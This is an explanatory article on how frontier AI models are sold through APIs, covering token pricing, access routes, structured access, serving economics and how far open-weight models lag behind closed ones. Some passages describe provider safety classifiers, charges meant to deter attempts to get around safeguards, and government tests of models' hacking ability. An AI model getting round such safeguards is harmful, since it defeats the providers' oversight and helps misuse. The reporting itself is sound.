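# Access to frontier AI models through commercial APIs, and whether it will remain the main route to them

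## What does it mean to use a model through an API?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their Claude and GPT models on their own computers or those of a cloud partner, and customers pay to send requests to the models over the internet without receiving copies of them. The requests go through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format that one program uses to send requests to another and receive answers. For example, a bank's customer-service software can send a question to Claude through the API and show the reply on the bank's website.

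Whoever operates the computers that run the model decides who may use it, for what purpose and for how long. API access therefore matters to competition policy and safety research as well as to programmers.

### Weights, inference and tokens

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for example by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Each request uses computing time, so providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Anthropic introduced its Claude Fable 5 model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 400-token question with a 250-token answer costs a little under two cents.

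A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Many people call all downloadable models "open source". In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses that term only for models released with their data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, and counts the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek models as open-weight only.

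### The path of a request

Suppose a small company sells a tool that uses a closed model to summarise contracts. When a user clicks a button, the company's program assembles a message containing the model's name, the text of the contract, an instruction and a limit on the length of the answer. It attaches an API key, a secret string that works much like a password, and sends everything to the provider's address.

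The provider's servers check the key first. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, each request counts as usage for a particular organisation and project, and a revoked key stops working within seconds. OpenAI also rejects requests with a valid key if they come from a country it does not support, from an organisation with no prepaid credit left, or from one that sends too many requests too quickly. Customers can set their own monthly spending caps, but OpenAI assigns a separate usage limit that only it can raise. Anthropic also places each customer in a tier with its own limits on monthly spending and on requests and tokens per minute, according to Anthropic's *API overview*.

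Several Claude models also come with classifiers, programs that check content for risky material and can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists separate categories for cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, plus a general one for everything else. A refusal arrives as a normal response with a label that the customer's program has to look for. If it comes partway through an answer, Anthropic advises discarding the partial text. Customers can have the API retry a declined request on a different Claude model, and for about an hour afterwards later turns of that conversation may go straight to the substitute. The reply names the model that wrote it, so programmers who check can detect the switch.

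OpenAI also checks a customer's past requests. It sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and may hold back a reply while it runs further tests. If an organisation repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold, OpenAI sends a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. The company holding the contract can protect itself by attaching an anonymous identifier for each of its users, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the rest. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

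If the request gets through, the provider's chips run the model, which produces the answer one token at a time. The provider sends the text back to the company's program, along with a count of the tokens used, which determines the bill, and a reference number that support staff can use to trace the request. Providers may also charge for requests they refuse. When a Claude classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, where it measures few false alarms, but not in the cyber category. The charge is meant to make large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards more expensive.

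The provider may also keep a record of prompts and responses. OpenAI logs them for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, though since March 2023 it has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. Some customers obtain OpenAI's approval for an exemption called zero data retention, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from a particular customer for a particular model.

The contract company, then, sees only the text it sends, the text it gets back and a few accompanying figures. It also cannot fully prevent the model from changing. OpenAI warns that behaviour can change from one snapshot of a model to the next, and recommends naming a fixed version in each request and testing the application regularly. Naming a version works only as long as the provider keeps that version running.

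### The routes to a model

The developer's API is one of several ways to use a model, and a developer can give different people different kinds of access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) calls the whole set of access arrangements for a model an "access regime". In its example, a company gives a government safety institute the model's weights, lets trusted researchers fine-tune the model through an API, and offers the public a chat window.

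| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can change or withdraw the model | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer, on its own or rented servers | The developer | Inputs, outputs and any extra figures the developer returns |
| Cloud reseller | The developer or the cloud company, depending on the service | Whoever runs the service; the developer also has a say through its contract | Much the same as through the developer's API |
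| First-party product, such as a chatbot or coding agent | The developer | The developer, which also controls the software around the model | What the product shows on the screen |
| Trusted access, for vetted customers only | The developer | The developer, which can also revoke one customer's approval | Inputs and outputs, including abilities closed to other customers |
| Open weights run by a third-party host | The host, and anyone else who downloads them | The host, for its own service; the user can move to another | Inputs and outputs through the host; everything in the weights after a download |
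| Open weights run by the user | The user | The user; the developer cannot recall the copy | The weights and the model's internal activity, but training data only if the developer publishes it |
| Internal deployment only | The developer | The developer | Nothing beyond what the developer chooses to publish |

The cloud row covers two different arrangements. For example, a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can buy Claude in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs that service itself, while AWS supplies the log-in system and the billing. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model, sets the limits and processes the data. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that model providers cannot enter the accounts where AWS keeps their models. It also says that Bedrock does not share the data with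 them, but that is too simple. AWS has a setting under which Bedrock can retain customers' data and share it with a model's provider, and customers need that setting to use certain models.

Trusted access can look like ordinary API access. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI grants approval for its specialised cyber models to a specific organisation and project, so anyone without that approval can't use a model just by entering its name.

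The two rows for open weights show why "hosted" and "closed" are separate properties. Large open-weight models need more computing power than most people own. Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that consumer hardware was unlikely to cope with them. So other companies download the weights, run them in data centres and sell access by API. This business is large enough that some developers address it in their licences. Lambert lists two open-weight models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose licences require companies selling inference to make a separate agreement once revenue passes $20 million. For the contract company, sending a request to such a host is almost the same as sending one to OpenAI. The difference matters if the host raises its prices or shuts down, because the same weights are available elsewhere.

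A model can also run on the user's own device and stay closed. Toby Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that phones often store a local copy of the model behind an augmented-reality filter. The maker can keep such a model closed by scrambling or encrypting its weights.

The main route depends on who is using the model. Software developers who want a closed model inside their own product use an API, from the model's developer or from a cloud company. The public mostly uses apps. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, and presumably few of them have ever handled an API key. The groups overlap, since everyone who uses the contract tool reaches a model through the contract company's API account. But a developer could close its API to other businesses and still sell its chatbot to the public.

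### From GPT-2 to structured access

Until 2019 developers tended to release their language models openly. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Citing concerns about malicious use, it withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters, or weights, in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI feared that the model would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and it staggered the release to give itself and outside partners time to study these risks.

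OpenAI used some of that research in its decision. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to publish the largest model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Meanwhile, a group of students had replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Releasing the models in stages had given OpenAI more time, but it could not take back the largest model's weights after publishing them.

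In the 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues expected somebody to build a public API for generating text at scale. They considered this a substantial threat because an easy interface would help people with no technical skill. Seven months later, OpenAI itself opened an API for GPT-3, the successor model, with access by application only. OpenAI (2020) said it had not published the weights because selling access would help pay for its research, few others could have used such large and costly models anyway, and an API let it respond to misuse after release. Its staff also reviewed each customer's app before it could go live. Since OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to choose an API, the decision is poor evidence of which mattered more. By September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

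Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, made a general argument for this practice. He proposed "structured access" as a middle way between publishing a model, which gives up control over what happens next, and keeping it private, which wastes its benefits and shuts out researchers. Shevlane argued that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information.

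Holding back only part of the information does not achieve the same result. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online and could use it without restriction, so there was no middle option that allowed good uses while blocking bad ones.

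Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or rebuilding the model without those rules. Publishing the weights makes the second set unenforceable, and therefore the first as well. The staged release of GPT-2 does not qualify as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing prevented users from modifying them. Shevlane compares structured access to a laboratory that prints DNA to order. The laboratory can screen each order, but a company that sells DNA printing machines cannot easily screen what its customers print. He adds in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that a developer who discovers serious harm later can still narrow or withdraw access. He also wanted the interfaces to give researchers a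 deeper view of a model than its answers alone.

The obvious objection is that all this gives power to the developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubted that publishing weights spreads power very far. It lets each person use a tool but gives them no say over how others use it, and the already powerful may gain most. For example, an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss just because the software is public. This is a fair point against the claim that openness makes people equal, but it does less to answer the objection, because API customers have no say in the rules either, unless somebody outside the company sets them. Nobody had done so when Shevlane wrote, and OpenAI was deciding for itself which uses of GPT-3 to permit. Two years later, Kembery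 and Reed still found companies' decisions about access ad hoc and opaque. Among the developers' safety frameworks they discussed, only Anthropic's included an explicit commitment on access.

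## Why are the largest models sold by the token instead of as downloads?

The largest models need servers that cost tens of thousands of dollars a month to rent, and few customers send enough requests to keep one busy. A company that hosts a model can share its servers among thousands of customers, which makes each answer much cheaper. This explains why people rent access, but not why Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, since a cloud company could host a downloaded copy of Claude just as efficiently. Their commercial reason is that they charge more than an answer costs to produce and need the difference to pay for research and training.

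### Fixed costs and serving costs

A developer pays for researchers, experiments and training runs before it sells anything, and those costs don't depend on how much the finished model is used. Serving costs grow with use, because every answer takes chip time and electricity. Leicht's *Cut Off* contrasts this with ordinary software. Microsoft can license one more copy of a program at almost no cost, while an AI developer needs more computing power, or "compute", for each new customer.

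The best public evidence on both kinds of cost is the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers. It also reports $9.7 billion for research computing, but that figure probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. Other figures from the filing, given in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the financial research firm Sacra, imply that all of Anthropic's compute in those six months cost about $8.9 billion.

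If the $2.4 billion was all compute, only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers. Most of the rest presumably went to building and testing models, though the accounts may list some serving costs, such as those for free chatbot use, under another heading.

### What makes an answer cheap or expensive

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the size of their current models, so the example here is Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters. These take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, or 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. Moonshot uses a 4-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, a site that tracks how fast different chips run models.

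To run the model at a useful speed, a server needs to hold all of the model's weights in the fast memory attached to its chips. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, have 1.1 terabytes in total, which is too little even for the 4-bit version. Eight of the newer B300 chips have a little over 2 terabytes, which is enough for the 4-bit version and leaves several hundred gigabytes for users' conversations. An 8-bit version would need a second server.

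Kimi K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Most of its layers contain 896 blocks of weights called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token, along with two that every token uses. Each token therefore uses only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, but the rest still have to be in memory because the next token may need them.

Processing a prompt token costs a provider less than generating an output token. The server has the whole prompt at the start, so it can process many tokens at once, and its speed is limited mainly by how much arithmetic the chips can do. It has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips fetch the active weights from memory, about 52 gigabytes for Kimi K3, and do fairly little arithmetic with them, so fetching takes most of the time. This is a large part of why Anthropic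 charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

The server can fetch less data per token by batching, or processing many users' requests together. If 200 people are each waiting for their next token, the server can fetch the weights once and produce 200 tokens. The saving with Kimi K3 is smaller than 200-fold because different tokens use different experts. If the tokens are spread evenly across the experts, 200 tokens will use nearly all of them, and the server will read almost the full 1.4 terabytes. That is 7 gigabytes per token, compared with 52 without batching, and it falls to 1.4 gigabytes with 1,000 users.

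A server with eight B300 chips can read about 64 terabytes a second from memory. At that speed, it could generate at most 1,200 tokens a second for a single user, or about 9,000 in total for a batch of 200. Real servers fall well short of both figures, partly because the chips also have to exchange data with one another. Batch size is limited too, because each conversation takes up memory and users in a larger batch wait longer for each token.

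Customers who can wait help the provider fill its batches. Anthropic gives a discount for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, because it can run that work when demand is low. It also charges less for a prompt that a customer sends repeatedly, because it can store the results of processing the prompt the first time.

### The cost of hosting Kimi K3 yourself

Suppose the company with the contract-summarising tool could rent an eight-chip server for $32 an hour ($4 per chip) and run Kimi K3 itself, instead of paying an API $5 per million tokens. Through the API, $32 would buy 6.4 million tokens, so the server would have to process that many an hour, or about 1,780 a second, to break even. Rents vary with the chip and the length of the contract, and the break-even point changes in proportion to the rent. At $64 an hour, it would be about 3,560 tokens a second.

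The table replaces the $5 with Anthropic's prices, as Sacra lists them, and keeps the assumed rent of $32. It averages input and output prices by assuming nine input tokens for each output token, a ratio the investor Tunguz (2026) uses to compare models.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Average price | Break-even rate if always busy | Break-even rate if busy 10% of the time |
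|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.80 | 3,170 tokens a second | 31,700 tokens a second |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5.60 | 1,590 tokens a second | 15,900 tokens a second |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $14.00 | 630 tokens a second | 6,300 tokens a second |

Nine in ten of these tokens are input, which the server can process quickly, so a busy server could plausibly reach the rates for constant use. But the company has to keep the server busy, because it pays the rent whether or not anyone is using the tool. A server that can process 5,000 tokens a second costs $1.78 per million tokens if it runs at that rate all day, which is less than any of the three Claude models costs. At 10% utilisation, it costs $17.80 per million, which is more than Fable 5.1.

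The server costs about $23,000 for a 30-day month, so a company that spends less than that on an API saves nothing by renting one. Summarising a 10,000-token contract in 1,000 tokens costs six cents with Opus 5.5, so the company would have to process 384,000 such contracts a month before the server paid for itself. If its customers work only a 40-hour week, the server is idle at least three-quarters of the time. The company also needs engineers to look after it, and a second server if the tool has to keep working when the first one breaks.

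The company could instead buy Kimi K3 by the token from a third-party host, which keeps its servers busy with requests from many customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026.

It is still possible to run a very large model at home. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*). This might suit a small law office that can't let documents leave the building, but it would be a poor way to serve thousands of customers.

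### Anthropic's margins

After $2.4 billion of serving costs, Anthropic has about 85% of its $16.28 billion in revenue left. Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had used data on compute to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. The figures are less contradictory than they look, because subtracting all of Anthropic's compute costs for the half-year, including compute for training, leaves about 45% of revenue. The 85% is the better guide to what Anthropic earns on an additional request, while the lower figure is closer to what it has left for salaries and everything else.

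Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis also estimate that Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of electrical capacity rose from about $16 million last year to more than $60 million, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese report on their discussion of the prospectus. An eight-chip server and its cooling need about 15 kilowatts. If the $60 million is an annual figure, Anthropic earns roughly $100 an hour from such a server, about three times the rent assumed above. This crude estimate also suggests that Anthropic charges far more than its serving costs.

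These margins are new. According to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, including training, in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 for each dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and what is known of its accounts comes from a leaked audited statement for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year. About 81% of its cost of revenue, the part of its costs most directly tied to sales, went to Microsoft. Patience puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in October 2026 at about $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that the press had reported earlier. The $50 billion figure is one month's revenue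 multiplied by twelve, and it does not measure margins.

### Where the revenue comes from

In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from charges based on usage and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra. The API's share is less than 79% because some of the usage revenue comes from Anthropic's own applications. Large companies that buy these applications pay for a seat and then for their usage at API rates, and subscribers can pay for more usage when they reach their limits. These figures don't show how much of the usage revenue comes from other companies' software.

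More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). This share overlaps with the other two categories because it describes who handles the sale, not what the customer pays for. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each cloud company or how much it pays each of them. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a token sold through Amazon is more or less profitable than one Anthropic sells directly.

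Selling through Amazon Bedrock gave Anthropic access to Amazon's customers and chips without large fixed contracts, according to a commentary that the economist Brad DeLong republished. Amazon paid for the data centres, and Anthropic still booked most of the revenue. That advantage matters less now that Anthropic has signed very large contracts of its own.

### Why most developers keep their best weights

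If Anthropic published the weights of Opus 5.5, Amazon or Fireworks could run the model for about what Anthropic pays, without having to recover the cost of training it. If the 85% margin applies to Opus 5.5, the output Anthropic sells for $20 costs about $3 to produce. A rival host could charge $6 and still keep half. Anthropic would have to cut its price or lose customers, and other hosts could then charge less than $6.

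If competition of this kind had pushed all of Anthropic's prices down to its serving costs in the first half of 2026, the same usage would have brought in $2.4 billion instead of $16.28 billion. Customers would have used more at the lower prices, but Anthropic would have earned almost nothing on the extra usage. OpenAI cited safety as well as money when it withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, but margins as large as Anthropic's would give a developer a strong reason to withhold its weights even if it saw no risk in publishing them.

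Open-weight models can also hold down the prices of competing closed models. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models are pushing inference prices down by 30% to 50% a year. Patience argues that they don't need a large market share to do this, because customers can threaten to switch. Tunguz found that the median open-weight frontier model in July 2026 was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

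The commentary that DeLong republished is more doubtful, relaying SemiAnalysis's view that open models were still noticeably worse at serious knowledge work and so put little pressure on the prices of the best closed models. But Cloutier and colleagues, who also write for SemiAnalysis, judged in August 2026 that open models could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the models that made Anthropic rich.

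The prospectus gives some support to both sides. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra, yet its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion over the same period. Anthropic keeps 85% of its revenue after paying to serve its models, so it is not yet selling near cost. Open models may be limiting what Anthropic can charge, but they have not made its best models a commodity.

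### Why some developers publish anyway

Moonshot AI sells access to Kimi K3 and also gives the weights away. At launch, it offered the model through its own apps and API and promised the weights by July 27 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). That gave it an eleven-day head start over other hosts.

Publishing its models also helps Moonshot reach customers it might never reach by itself. An American company that won't send its data to China can use Kimi K3 through Fireworks. Sacra reports that Fireworks offers the model on servers in the United States and keeps no data. The programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model. Moonshot doesn't need its own chips for either use, and its licence lets it negotiate a payment from large hosts. A company with a small market share gives up less by publishing than Anthropic would, and gains more from the attention.

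Meta has less to lose from publishing weights because it makes its money from advertising. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell them through. Cheap models do little harm to Meta's advertising business, and they hurt competitors that depend on selling tokens. It is uncertain whether this was Meta's motive, but the company kept the stronger model closed.

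### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

The price of a given level of ability tends to fall quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.1, which cost $75 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 is far more capable and costs $20. Prices fall because developers find more efficient designs, newer chips do more work per dollar, and competitors catch up.

None of this guarantees that the best model on sale will become cheaper. Leicht argues that customers may next year get the abilities of Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026, for very little, while its successor will cost more than Mythos did. He says frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive for years, but Anthropic's token prices haven't risen steadily. Its top price for general customers fell from $75 for Opus 4.1 to $25 for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then rose to $50 with Fable 5.

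His claim fits better with customers' total spending. An agent working on a long task may send hundreds of requests, so the bill can rise even as the price per token falls. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, according to Sacra, although some of the increase comes from giving the models more work rather than from a higher cost per task. Costs should fall for a firm that needs the same contracts summarised each year, but they may rise for one that has to keep up with competitors who use the best model.

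The difference matters to developers too, because they have only a short time to earn back what they spent on a model. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released since April.

### When there aren't enough chips

A software company can meet a surge in demand by selling more copies. An AI provider that runs short of chips has to limit usage, delay new customers or find more capacity at a higher price, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Limits on API customers' tokens per minute are one way to ration scarce capacity, though they also protect the service from abuse and sudden surges. Flat-fee subscriptions make the problem harder because each further request within the plan's allowance uses chips but brings in no additional revenue. Leicht says that leading developers have repeatedly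 run short of capacity and cut back what they offer.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute and went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Sacra reports that Anthropic also booked about $2 billion in charges that quarter for matching charitable donations, more than three times the loss, so the headline puts too much of the blame on compute. The expensive compute did still hurt Anthropic's finances. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, which Anthropic attributed mainly to the short-term purchases.

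Anthropic gets much of its compute from companies that compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that they could put those needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has therefore arranged to use up to $120.5 billion of compute from Elon Musk's SpaceX through 2029. It is also leasing $125.2 billion of capacity over five years for data centres that it will control more directly.

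Some of the scarcity is the developer's own choice. Anthropic appears to spend far more of its compute budget on research than on serving paying customers, so it could serve more of them, or raise their rate limits, by training less. But it would then risk falling behind with its next model.

Having too many chips would also be a problem. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It owes much of this no matter how little its customers use, as Kahn points out, and many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. If demand fell, Anthropic would be paying for idle chips, and selling tokens at almost any price would be better than selling none, so it would have a strong reason to keep its API open to as many customers as possible. It is already trying to reduce the risk by offering cheaper tokens to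 companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel.

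## How close are downloadable models to the best hosted ones?

By most measurements, the best open-weight models can do what the best closed models on the market could do two to seven months earlier, and they usually cost less. A company that loses access to Claude or GPT, or finds it too expensive, therefore has an alternative. Its quality depends on the task and on whether developers keep publishing weights.

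### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026) measured it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights were published on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

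The lag grows by one day every day and falls when someone releases a stronger open model, so release-day figures are lower than an average over several months. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on December 1, 2026. A company that can't use Chinese models is about three months further behind the best hosted models than one that can.

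A lag in days doesn't show how far ahead the leader is. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368, which was 31 points above Kimi's. If Claude had scored 400, Kimi would still have been 93 days behind, because Raschka counts back to the first closed model that reached Kimi's score. Nobody yet knows how long an open model will take to reach 368.

Other measurements use different tests and rules. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages results over long periods, using an index that combines many standard tests. Its *Open-weight models* adds results on hacking and on understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking ability. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation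 (CAISI), covers a single model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Measurement | What it tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | The best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
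| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models as a group | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

Epoch's four-month figure depends on how it defines catching up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The index scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

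For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 153.7. The difference is small enough that Kimi might pass Epoch's test. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

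The lag also varies with the task. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular hacking skill, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or is bad at long plans.

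AISI's comparison ends just before April 2026, when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, improved on earlier hacking results by some of the widest margins AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would do the same. Z.ai may have done so by September, when an American developer reported that its newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months puts Z.ai further behind. It comes from an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder reports a lag of 5.7 months from another study, which used 291 hacking tasks.

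Outside hacking, open models match closed ones on some tasks and are well behind on others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 went straight to first place in a contest where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. On a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The widest difference was in finding several facts scattered through a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Companies ran most of these tests on their own models, so small differences mean little.

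Developers can also raise a model's benchmark scores by training it on close imitations of the questions, and the questions themselves sometimes get into the training data. Researchers who compared 17 benchmarks found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. They set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later.

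Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The public and private benchmarks test different things, and every benchmark the researchers classed as a reasoning test was private. People who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has had access to one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which may have helped its own models. Still, Epoch expects its figures to understate the gap because open models do worse on private tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they still use Fable for their daily work. Their reasons are that Anthropic has built better software around its model and that developers can easily train for public benchmarks.

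All these measurements leave out closed models that the public can't use. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. Measuring from the end of training could therefore add several months to the lag, although open-weight developers also take time to test and release their models.

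It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 to between 4 and 7. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over five months, so one slow release could account for the change. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap had been growing since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025.

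Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer makes an advance, such as models that reason at length before answering, and others work out how to copy it, partly by training on the leading model's outputs (distillation). By their count, open models catch up in half the time with each new cycle. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the first reliable agent. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it, so using GPT-5.2 as the benchmark, the catch-up time fell by about 30% rather than half. There have been only three cycles so far, which is thin evidence for a trend.

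### The price gap

Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that a million output tokens cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable, $15 with Kimi K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $0.87 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The discount is smaller for the strongest open models. According to Mozilla, the best open model at the start of September was three points behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much.

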